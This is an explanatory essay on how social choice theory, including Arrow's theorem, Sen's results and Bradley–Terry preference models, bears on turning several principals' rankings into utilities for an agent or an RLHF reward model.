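# Turning several people's rankings into utilities an agent can act on: what social choice theory can justify

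## The problem: many rankings in, one set of numbers out

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences, votes or judgments into collective decisions. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet laid its foundations in 18th-century France with rival ways of counting votes, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern, axiomatic form in 1951. Its textbook cases are elections and committees, but the same mathematics applies to an agent, human or machine, that acts for several people, called its principals. Each principal ranks the agent's options from best to worst, and the agent receives the full list of rankings, called a profile.

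A profile is nearly enough when the agent has to deliver only one option and is certain to get it, because then it just needs a winner. But most actions can go wrong. Suppose a family's assistant can book a decent hotel today or wait for a better one that may sell out, leaving only a bad one. Even if everyone in the family has ranked the three hotels, the assistant can't tell whether waiting is worth it. For that it needs numbers that show how much better the best hotel is than the decent one, and how much worse the bad one is. The question is whether anyone can justify a rule for turning the rankings into such numbers, or at least into choices about as good as the numbers would have given.

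*Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual reasons for collecting rankings instead of asking people for utilities. People find it hard to work out utilities for options and burdensome to state them precisely, but most can rank options fairly easily. And an observer who sees only people's choices can often infer just the order of their preferences.

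### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why ordinal utilities are useless for comparing gambles. One gamble offers an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But the 5 only marks the best of the four outcomes, so we could replace it with 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better.

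Cardinal utility also records how large the differences are. The standard way to measure it, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to offer people gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they don't mind which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The two scales differ in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but they rank all gambles the same way. In general, *u* and *au* + *b* describe the same preferences for any positive *a* and any *b*.

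This leftover freedom is harmless when we consider only one person, but it becomes a serious problem when we combine several people's utilities. Two people might both answer 3/4, so that their cardinal utilities match exactly, even though one longs for Cardiff and dreads Amsterdam while the other finds all three places mildly disappointing. Whether sending the first to Cardiff does more good than sending the second is an interpersonal comparison, which we can't make from information about each person's own gambles, however much of it we have.

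### One profile, two winners

Suppose 51 of 100 principals rank A over B over C, and the other 49 rank B over C over A.

Plurality, the simplest rule, counts first places, and A wins by 51 to 49. Another approach is to compare the options two at a time. The majority margin of one option over another is the share of principals who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A has a margin of 2 percentage points over B and the same over C, while B has a margin of 100 points over C, since everyone prefers B. An option that a majority prefers to each of the others is a Condorcet winner, and here that is A. Copeland's rule orders the options by how many of these majority contests they win, which is two for A, one for B and none for C. (A Condorcet winner need not exist. If a third of a group ranks x over y over z, another third y over z over x, and the last third z over x over y, then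 two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x.)

Under the Borda count, each principal gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second 1 and a last 0. A gets 2 points from each of 51 people, for a total of 102. B gets 51 points from the majority and 98 from the minority, for a total of 149, and wins. An option's Borda score equals the number of individual comparisons it wins, so B's unanimous victory over C adds 100 points to B's score. Copeland's rule gives that victory the same weight as A's narrow victory over B.

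| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places (plurality) | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| Majority contests won (Copeland) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| Total welfare, each principal's utilities running from 0 to 1 | 51 | 49 to 100 | 0 to 49 |

Condorcet published a split of this sort in 1785. In his example, which has 81 voters, one option beats both rivals by majority, but another leads on Borda points by 109 to 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists modern defenders of each winner and describes the debate as unsettled.

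Comparing total welfare seems a natural way to decide between A and B. Suppose every principal assigns a utility of 1 to their favourite option and 0 to their least favourite. A is then worth 1 to each of the 51 and 0 to each of the 49, for a total of 51. B is worth 1 to each of the 49 and somewhere between 0 and 1 to each of the 51. If *b* is the average value of B to the 51, B's total is 49 + 51*b*, which can lie anywhere from 49 to 100. A is therefore better if *b* is below 2/51, or about 0.04, and B is better if *b* is above that.

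That threshold is very low. *b* falls below it only if a typical member of the majority would give up B for a 4% chance of A and a 96% chance of C. B may well be the better choice, as most readers will suspect, but that suspicion comes from a view of what people are generally like. The profile is equally compatible with a majority who find B almost as bad as C.

The table also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If the outcome mattered three times as much to each of the 51 as to each of the 49, the rankings would be the same, but A's total would be 153 and B's would be 49 + 153*b*, so A would be the better option for any *b* up to about 0.68.

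Even with only two options, rankings can fail to show which one would produce more welfare. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes a group that splits evenly between a and b, so the rankings give no reason to favour either. Suppose the tie is broken in favour of a. The people who prefer a might be nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while those who prefer b have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. Then b would have produced about three times as much welfare as a.

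Noisy answers do not generally show how much welfare each option would bring. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider people who sometimes pick the option they like less, and do so more often when the two are close in utility. Two populations can choose at identical rates even though the options would bring them different amounts of welfare, unless the chance of picking an option rises linearly with the difference in utility.

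### What a rule can return

Rules differ in what they return as well as in whom they favour. The simplest output is a single option. The second is a lottery, which gives each option a probability. An agent could draw a principal at random and take that person's favourite, which in the running example gives A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected welfare of that lottery is between about 50 and 75, a narrower range than B's and never much below A's 51. The third is a score for every option, which an agent needs to weigh plans with uncertain results.

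A voting rule's scores are harder to justify than its choice of winner. Suppose the agent can have B for certain or try a plan that yields A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. Plurality and Copeland's rule both rank A first, B second and C last. If the agent uses plurality scores as utilities, the plan is worth 0.9 × 51 = 45.9 against 49 for B, so the agent should take B. If it uses Copeland scores, the plan is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 against 1 for B, so the agent should try the plan. A good argument for a rule's ordering is therefore not enough to justify using its scores to calculate expected utility.

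In principle, the agent could avoid the difficulty by treating each plan as an option and asking the principals to rank the plans. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method again, and it may work for a handful of plans. But there are infinitely many possible gambles, and someone would still have to combine the rankings.

### Three kinds of justification

The traditional way to defend a rule is to list axioms, the properties a good rule should have, and ask which rules satisfy them. This works well for two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to changes of vote, so that one voter switching to an option breaks a tie in its favour. The approach works much less well for three or more options because, by Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining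 rankings into a collective ranking meets five plausible-looking conditions at once. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which left only orderings to work with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts that Amartya Sen took the theorem as evidence that orderings provide too little information.

The other two kinds of justification appeal to welfare. One assumes a probability distribution over people's utilities and picks the option with the highest expected welfare, given the rankings. If a middle-ranked option is worth 0.5 on average, B's expected total in the running example is 74.5 against 51 for A. These totals are exactly half the Borda points, and a theorem proved by Boutilier and colleagues explains why. If each person's utilities come from a uniform distribution over an interval, no rule can achieve higher expected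 welfare than choosing the Borda winner. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to supply the distribution.

The remaining kind is a worst-case guarantee, which requires no distribution. It limits how badly a choice could turn out under the least favourable utilities that fit the rankings. On the 0-to-1 scale, choosing A could give a welfare of 51 when B would have given 100, while choosing B could give 49 when A would have given 51. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced the name "distortion" for this kind of loss. The drawback of this approach is that a very unlikely set of utilities can determine the choice.

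Both welfare tests favour B here, but the Condorcet criterion requires choosing A. The tests also assume more than the axioms do. Boutilier and colleagues list three assumptions behind their approach: that people have cardinal utilities, that these utilities can be compared between people, and that the aim is to maximise their sum. They grant that none of the three holds in every setting. An argument from axioms can avoid all three, but then it doesn't measure how good the chosen option is.

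### Why AI researchers took up the question

Developers of language models now face a version of this problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives every possible output a numerical score. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, so the scores serve as utilities.

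In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the fitting step assumes there is one true reward function, which everybody's answers reflect apart from noise. When people disagree, the procedure still produces a single set of scores, so it must be combining their preferences somehow. They call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of aggregation. Halpern and colleagues argued similarly two years later that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model is no longer purely statistical, because it sets trade-offs between their values.

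The choice of rule can change which option comes first. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable rules each rank a different option first. The rules are the Borda count, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and ranked pairs (which, when majorities form a cycle, drops the narrowest majority in the cycle).

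They propose making the rule explicit and sketch several ways to do so. A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and developers could merge the rankings by a rule they choose before fitting the reward model. Developers could instead model each evaluator's ratings separately and combine the predicted ratings into a social score, which is attractive but requires ratings that mean the same thing for everyone. Or the system could simulate a vote among a representative set of evaluators and return the winning response, without computing a collective score.

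Companies already collect rankings of this kind. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses to at least five prompts, on subjects where the best answer may be a matter of opinion. OpenAI compared the rankings with its written specification for model behaviour and focused on preferences participants shared. It left disagreements where "no single default will satisfy everyone" for later research.

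## Why rankings alone do not yield a collective utility

A rule that assigns every option a collective utility also produces a collective ranking, because the agent can sort the options by utility. So if no acceptable rule produces a collective ranking, none produces collective utilities. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but it therefore applies to utilities too.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take a profile and return a collective order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on such a rule, in the form that has become standard:

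- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible profile, including profiles with ties. Three options allow 13 different rankings, so three principals can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- Ordering: the answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It must be transitive, so if A is at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C.
- Unanimity (or "weak Pareto"): if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective order puts A above B.
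- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective order of A and B depends only on how each principal orders A and B.
- No dictator: there is no principal whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of principals. Majority rule meets them all when there are only two options. Bonifacio (2026) notes in *Dictatorial profiles* that there need not be a single dictator when there are infinitely many principals. That exception doesn't apply here, because no agent serves infinitely many people.

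### How the conditions collide

Suppose Priya ranks A over B over C, Quentin ranks B over C over A, and Rosa ranks C over A over B. Majorities of two to one put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Because of this cycle, majority voting fails the ordering condition, although it meets the other four.

To produce a ranking, the agent has to break the cycle. If it ranks A over B over C, it sides with Priya alone on A against C. IIA then requires the rule to put A above C in every profile where Priya prefers A and the other two prefer C, wherever B stands. Now suppose Priya ranks A over C over B, while Quentin and Rosa both rank C over B over A. The rule must still put A above C. Everyone prefers C to B, so C goes above B. By transitivity, A goes above B, so Priya also prevails on this pair, although the other two prefer B.

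Calling every two-to-one split a tie doesn't help. If Priya and Quentin rank A over B over C, and Rosa ranks C over A over B, then A ties with C and C ties with B, so A should tie with B, even though all three people prefer A to B.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states Arrow's theorem as the claim that any rule meeting the other four conditions must violate transitivity.

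### A complete proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) contains a proof short enough to go through in full. The proof starts with any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, ordering, unanimity and IIA, and finds its dictator.

Suppose every principal ranks some option B either at the very top or at the very bottom. Then the collective order must also put B at the very top or the very bottom, even if half the principals put it first and half put it last. If it didn't, there would be two other options, A and C, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now suppose everyone who doesn't already prefer C to A moves C to just above A. Since B is at one end of each person's ranking, this changes nobody's order of A and B, or of B and C. By IIA, the collective order of those two pairs also stays the same, so by transitivity A is at least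 as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so unanimity requires C to be above A, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose every principal ranks B last. By unanimity, B is last in the collective order. The principals then move B from the bottom of their rankings to the top, one at a time. Once all of them have done so, B is first in the collective order, again by unanimity. One of these moves must be the first to shift B off the bottom of the collective order, and since B can only be at the top or the bottom, that move takes it straight to the top. We call the person who makes this move the pivotal principal.

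The pivotal principal decides every pair that doesn't include B. To see this, suppose the pivotal principal prefers A to C, two options other than B, and everyone else orders A and C however they like. By IIA, the position of B doesn't affect the collective order of A and C, so we can place B as in the last row of this table.

| | Principals who moved earlier | Pivotal principal | Principals yet to move | Collective order |
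|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the pivotal move | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| Just after the pivotal move | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test profile | B first | A over B over C | B last | A over B over C |

In the test profile, each person orders A and B as they did just before the pivotal move, when B was last in the collective ranking, so the collective ranking puts A above B. Each person orders B and C as they did just after the move, when B was first in the collective ranking, so it puts B above C. By transitivity, it puts A above C, as the pivotal principal prefers.

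That leaves the pairs that include B, such as A and B. Repeating the argument with C in B's place shows that somebody decides every pair that doesn't include C, including A and B. This must be the pivotal principal, whose move changed the collective order of A and B while everyone else's ranking stayed the same. That could not have happened if somebody else decided the pair. The pivotal principal is therefore a dictator.

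### Full utilities without comparisons between people

In 1970 Sen proved that Arrow's conditions are still incompatible when principals report cardinal utilities instead of rankings, if nothing relates one person's scale to another's. The collective order must then stay the same when we replace each person's utilities *uᵢ* with *aᵢuᵢ* + *bᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is positive and both numbers can vary from person to person. In this setting, IIA requires the collective order of A and B to depend only on everyone's utilities for A and B.

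Suppose one person gives A a utility of 0.9 and B 0.1, while another gives A 0.51 and B 0.50. Multiplying the first person's utilities by 1.25 and subtracting 0.125 turns them into 1 and 0. Subtracting 0.50 from the second person's and multiplying by 100 also gives 1 and 0. Because each person's scale is arbitrary, two utilities show which option that person prefers but not by how much. A third option would help, because ratios of utility differences stay the same when the scale changes, but independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules out using one. Only each person's order of each pair is left, so Arrow's original theorem applies, as *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains.

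So even an agent that had recovered every principal's utilities perfectly would have no rule that meets Arrow's conditions.

An agent could rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them up. This produces collective utilities but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If someone comes to dislike their worst option more, the gaps between their other options shrink on the 0-to-1 scale, and the collective order of those options can change. The method also compares utilities between people, because it treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone.

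### The ways out and what they cost

Most voting rules for three or more options avoid the theorem's conclusion by violating IIA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of social choice theory gives an example with 15 people. Six rank the options x, z, w, y; eight rank them z, x, y, w; and one ranks them y, x, z, w. Under the Borda count, z beats x by 37 points to 36. If the last person switches to x, y, w, z, then x beats z by 37 to 36, even though that person still prefers x to z and nobody else has changed their ranking. So if an agent uses the Borda count, people's opinions about y and w can decide which of x and z ranks higher. Weaker versions of IIA limit this dependence. The Stanford course chapter *Aggregation* describes one that lets a rule take account of how many options each person ranks between the two being compared.

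Another approach is to allow fewer profiles. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, such as temperature, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The encyclopedia's example is three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot over warm over cold, Mama ranks cold over warm over hot, and Baby ranks warm over hot over cold. Majorities prefer warm to both alternatives and hot to cold, so there is no cycle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Here the median voter is Baby, so warm wins.

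The three-person cycle is not single-peaked, however we line up the options, because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options last, and in the cycle every option is last for somebody. Morreau (2025) leaves the proof as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

To rely on Black's theorem, the agent must know in advance what shape people's preferences have. That is plausible for a thermostat setting or the size of a budget, but much less so for holidays that differ in price, weather and distance. Cycles may be uncommon anyway. They are probable in large groups if all profiles are equally likely, but according to the encyclopedia, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Black's theorem also supplies only a ranking, not utilities.

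*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) emphasises that Arrow's theorem concerns deterministic rules. An agent could therefore return a lottery instead. In the three-person cycle, it could give each option a one-third chance, which favours nobody, but the same rankings could then lead to different outcomes on different days. The lottery's probabilities also aren't utilities, because they determine how often the agent picks A but not how much risk it should take to get A.

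The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to compare gains and losses between people. An agent that can do this can rank options by total utility, which meets all of Arrow's conditions, including IIA. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) tries to justify such comparisons instead of assuming them, though not for every profile. Shared grades may be enough. When an odd number of people mark each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, ranking the options by their median grade also meets the conditions. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left grades out. But people have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies. Both approaches require somebody to supply and defend a comparison that the rankings don't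 contain.

### Should an agent satisfy IIA?

The case for IIA is partly practical. Under IIA, an agent choosing between two options needs to ask people about only those two, and nobody's opinion of some far-fetched third option can change the choice. Arrow later argued that society can't observe preferences among options that aren't available, so its decisions shouldn't depend on them. The political scientist Iain McLean also warns that without IIA "you have gross manipulability". Under the Borda count, for example, people can help their favourite by pretending to dislike its main rival.

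Arrow's argument from observability supports a weaker condition than IIA. Gerry Mackie, a critic of IIA, illustrates this with the US presidential election of 2000. It seems right that the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush shouldn't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as observable as anyone's. Arrow's best-known example has a different flaw. He wrote that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But nobody's preferences change in that example, and IIA concerns what happens when they do.

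The main objection to IIA for an agent is that it excludes evidence about strength of preference. Someone who ranks eight options between A and B probably cares more about the choice between them than someone who ranks A and B next to each other, and an agent estimating welfare would want to use that evidence. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), which takes a Bayesian approach, calls it "an unfortunate idea" to impose IIA on every ethical method of combining preferences, and rejects the common view of Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox.

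IIA can also prevent an agent from using a test of fairness. In an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of a fair division is that neither would rather have the other's basket. To apply it, an agent must know how Ann and Bob feel about swapping baskets, even if nobody has proposed a swap. Under IIA, the agent can't use that information when deciding whether to move an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann.

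IIA therefore looks like a poor axiom for an agent that aims to serve people well. The good reasons for it are that extra information takes effort to collect and that people may misreport it to manipulate the outcome. An agent can weigh these problems against the information's value. If it treats IIA as absolute, it ignores the information even when people report it honestly and collecting it takes no effort.

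### How far the theorems apply to AI alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, treating the people who compare a model's outputs as voters and the outputs as options. Any rule for combining their preferences that satisfies unanimity, transitivity and IIA must give all the power to one person. Mishra concluded that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI systems democratically, and recommended that developers disclose the rule they use.

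The recommendation is sensible because different rules can pick different winners, but the conclusion doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. The theorem shows that no rule has all five properties, but one rule could still be better than the rest. Someone who gives up IIA can add other conditions, and some sets of conditions are met by only one rule. The theorem is also about rules that must handle every possible profile, so it doesn't show that any particular group's preferences are hard to combine.

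One of Mishra's examples shows that an agent can sometimes choose well without a satisfactory collective order. Of the people comparing three outputs, 30% rank them 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. The majorities form a cycle: 55% prefer output 1 to output 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Yet output 2 has the most first places and the highest Borda score, and it also wins under ranked pairs, which drops the 55% majority because it is the narrowest. Output 1 wins under instant runoff. An assistant that has to give only one answer could reasonably give output 2 without settling how the other two compare.

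An agent that needs only a choice, not a full ranking, does not completely escape the problem. Agents often choose in stages, comparing two plans and then comparing the winner with a third. In the three-person cycle, an agent that follows the majority at each stage ends up with C if it starts with A and B, but with A if it starts with B and C, so whoever sets the agenda picks the winner. The agent can avoid this dependence on the agenda by requiring transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that this weaker requirement, combined with Arrow's other conditions, gives power to an oligarchy, a group whose shared preferences always prevail and whose members each have a veto. Rules that return a single winner face a separate impossibility theorem when principals may lie about their preferences. RLHF with a reward model, by contrast, produces a complete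 order because the model gives every output a number, so it must break at least one of Arrow's other conditions.

Mishra also relied on Sen's liberal paradox, published in 1970. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each decides what he reads, Lewd reads the book, yet both would prefer that Prude read it. Sen proved that no rule that works for every profile of rankings can always respect unanimous preferences and also give two people the final say over even one private matter each.

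Mishra inferred from this that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" and that developers should align systems with particular groups instead. That conclusion is too strong, because a system that lets each user decide what it shows them can respect everyone's private choices. It violates unanimity only when people care so much about what others see that they would all prefer a different arrangement.

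Arrow's theorem also does not rule out a collective utility if developers are willing to compare people's utilities. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of what the system does. They give each person a weight, add up the weighted utilities, and show that finding the system with the highest total is a standard optimisation problem. Their method works for any set of weights on people, but somebody has to choose those weights and put everyone's utilities on a common scale.

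## How comparisons can reveal strength of preference

An agent can estimate utilities without asking people for numbers. It can ask which option they prefer and learn how strong the preference is by offering gambles, repeating the question, or timing the answers. All three methods can work for one person, but repeating the question causes problems when the agent pools answers from different people.

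### Choosing between gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, often called the standard gamble, needs only a series of ordinary choices. Suppose Tom belongs to the family whose assistant is booking a hotel, and his utility is set at 0 for the bad hotel and 1 for the best. He prefers the decent hotel to an even chance of the best and the bad, so its utility is above 0.5. He prefers the gamble when the chance of the best hotel rises to 75%, so the decent hotel's utility is below 0.75. Each further answer can halve the remaining range, and ten questions would fix the utility to within 0.001. If it turns out to be 0.7 and the best hotel has a 60% chance of staying available, waiting has an expected utility of only 0.6 for Tom, so he would want the assistant to book the decent hotel now.

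Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions. The person must be able to rank all gambles consistently. No outcome can be so good or so bad that no odds would balance it. The independence condition requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after we mix both, in the same proportion, with a third. Independence also lets us swap an outcome for a gamble that Tom likes equally well. Suppose a website offers an even chance of the decent hotel and the bad one. We can replace the decent hotel with a 70% chance of the best, so the offer is worth the same to Tom as a 35% chance of the best hotel. We can reduce every gamble over the three hotels to a chance of the best one in this way, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

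Many people violate independence. In a version of a problem the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953, they prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No set of utilities fits both choices, so the utilities an agent measures for such people depend on which gambles it offers.

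People also waver between options. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had people accept or refuse bets. The researchers treated a bet that someone accepted about half the time as a sign of indifference, and calculated utilities from those bets. In the other choices, people didn't always pick the option with the higher estimated utility, but they picked it more often when the difference in utility was larger.

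### Measuring preferences by their noise

That pattern suggests a second method, which needs no gambles. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's apparent value varies around its true value with a normally distributed error, and that people pick whichever option looks better at the time. If two options are close in value, the errors often reverse their order. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different error distribution, which gives a simpler formula:

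P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The inverse temperature β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the better option. The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to whole rankings. It picks the first-place option with probability proportional to exp(βu), then picks second place from the remaining options in the same way, and so on.

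If one person answers often enough, we can solve the formula for the utility difference between x and y, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β, where *p* is the share of times they pick x over y. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee over cocoa 60% of the time. The logarithms are 2.20 and 0.41, so the gap between tea and coffee is about 5.4 times the gap between coffee and cocoa. The model also predicts that this person will pick tea over cocoa 93% of the time, which the agent can check.

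Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that repeating the same comparisons enough times would recover a person's utilities except for a constant added to all of them. If β is unknown, the unit is arbitrary too, as it is with the standard gamble. But people remember their earlier answers and may just repeat them. Large gaps are also hard to measure. With β = 5, a gap of 1 gives a win rate of 99.3% and a gap of 2 gives 99.995%. If a person answers each comparison the same way every time, their answers reveal only the order of the options.

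### Does noise track strength of preference?

The method assumes that people waver more when the choice matters less to them, and there is good evidence that the two are linked. People judge which of two lights is brighter more reliably when the difference is larger, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1937 study that found the same pattern for favourite colours.

But the noise in people's choices also depends on how hard the options are to compare. Almost everyone would take £10.10 over £10 every time, although ten pence hardly matters to them. The same people might change their minds daily about which of two careers to pursue, because they can't foresee how either would turn out. An agent that used noise to measure strength of preference would wrongly conclude that they care more about the ten pence than about their choice of career.

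A more basic problem, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out, is that choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences, even their order, without an assumption about the noise. Suppose that, depending on mood, someone's utility for x is 1 higher than for y on 80% of days and 9 lower on the rest. This person picks x four times out of five, but x's utility is 1 lower on average, so y is better for them overall. An observer who sees only the choices can't rule this out. Assumptions about noise can also change scientific conclusions. In one data set from 2000, rivals to expected utility theory fitted better when the noise was assumed to be equally large in every question, but they had no advantage once it was allowed to vary.

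### What response times add

People usually decide faster when the gap between the options is larger, even when they only have to say which of two numbers is bigger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity in place of assumptions about the noise. Suppose that, by any deadline we set, a person has chosen x at least as often as y. If larger gaps always produce faster choices, x must have at least as high an average utility as y. The moody person fails this test because the gap of −9 produces the fastest choices, so at a short enough deadline all the choices are for y.

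To learn the size of the gap, the agent needs a model that includes response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap, and the person answers when the walk reaches a boundary, at *b* for x or −*b* for y. If we ignore response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2*b*. Response times help when two people's choice frequencies are the same. For example, if two people with the same boundary both pick x every time, and one takes half as long on average, that person's gap is about twice as large.

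*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that adding response times to choice data improved predictions of choices. Adding them also raised people's estimated discount factors, which made them appear more patient.

Slow answers can have other causes, such as distraction or a cautious temperament. Someone who compares two long responses from a language model probably spends most of the time reading. Developers would also have to record how long each answer took, because standard data sets for training language models don't include this.

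### Why pooling breaks the method

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, often with only one answer from each. They can calculate a win rate and invert the Bradley–Terry formula, but the result is generally not the average utility gap. Suppose β = 5, a tenth of the population strongly prefers x, and everyone else slightly prefers y.

| | Strong minority | Mild majority | Whole population |
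|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Utility of x minus utility of y | 1.0 | −0.044 | 0.06 on average |
| Chance of picking x | 99.3% | 44.5% | 50.0% |

The pooled win rate is 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent, even though x has the higher average utility. The minority's utility gap is about 23 times as large as the majority's, but it moves the chance of picking x only nine times as far from 50%, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as gaps grow. Since the majority is nine times as large, the two groups' effects on the win rate cancel out.

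More answers would only measure the 50% more precisely. Halpern and colleagues noted that the same problem arises whenever the link function, which turns utility gaps into choice probabilities, isn't linear. If the link is linear, each extra unit of utility adds the same amount to the win rate, whoever gets it, so the average win rate gives the average gap. Gölz and colleagues describe a 2011 model with this property, in which each person's utilities add up to 1 and each person votes for an option with a probability equal to the utility they get from it. An option's expected number of votes therefore equals its total utility. The Bradley–Terry curve isn't linear, so an agent that relies on pooled comparisons can lose welfare no matter how many it collects.

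### What restores the missing information

If the agent knows which answers came from the same person and has enough from each, it can measure everyone's gaps separately and then average them. In the example, even three answers each would be informative if the noise is independent each time. About 17.7% of people would pick x all three times and 15.4% would pick y all three times, whereas both figures would be 12.5% if everyone were indifferent. The excess over 12.5% shows that people really disagree, and the higher figure for x suggests that the people who prefer x have firmer preferences. Two answers each would show the disagreement but not which side's preferences are firmer, because 27.7% would pick x twice and the same share would pick y twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers the possibility that some people have no preference and a forced choice hides this. Letting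 them abstain would help to reveal it.

Two comparisons per person can be enough if preferences have a known structure. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that each person's weights form a vector of length 1. They also assume that the agent can find pairs of options whose features differ in any direction. Two comparisons per person then determine the whole distribution of weights in the population. A single graded comparison per person, which asks whether they prefer one option to another by more than some threshold, is also enough for almost every threshold.

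Under these assumptions, and without noise in the answers, one comparison per person is enough to find the average utility of every option. Suppose there are two features, so that each person's weights are an arrow from the centre of a circle. The person says yes to any direction within 90 degrees of the arrow and no to the rest, so the average of the "yes" directions points along the arrow. Since every arrow has the same length, the agent can ask different people about different directions and still recover the average arrow. This is consistent with the result about pooled win rates, because assuming equal length limits how strongly anyone can care and fixes in advance how different people's utilities compare. One comparison per person still can't show how much people differ. If half the population has the opposite weights to the other half, every question splits them evenly, whatever the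 weights are.

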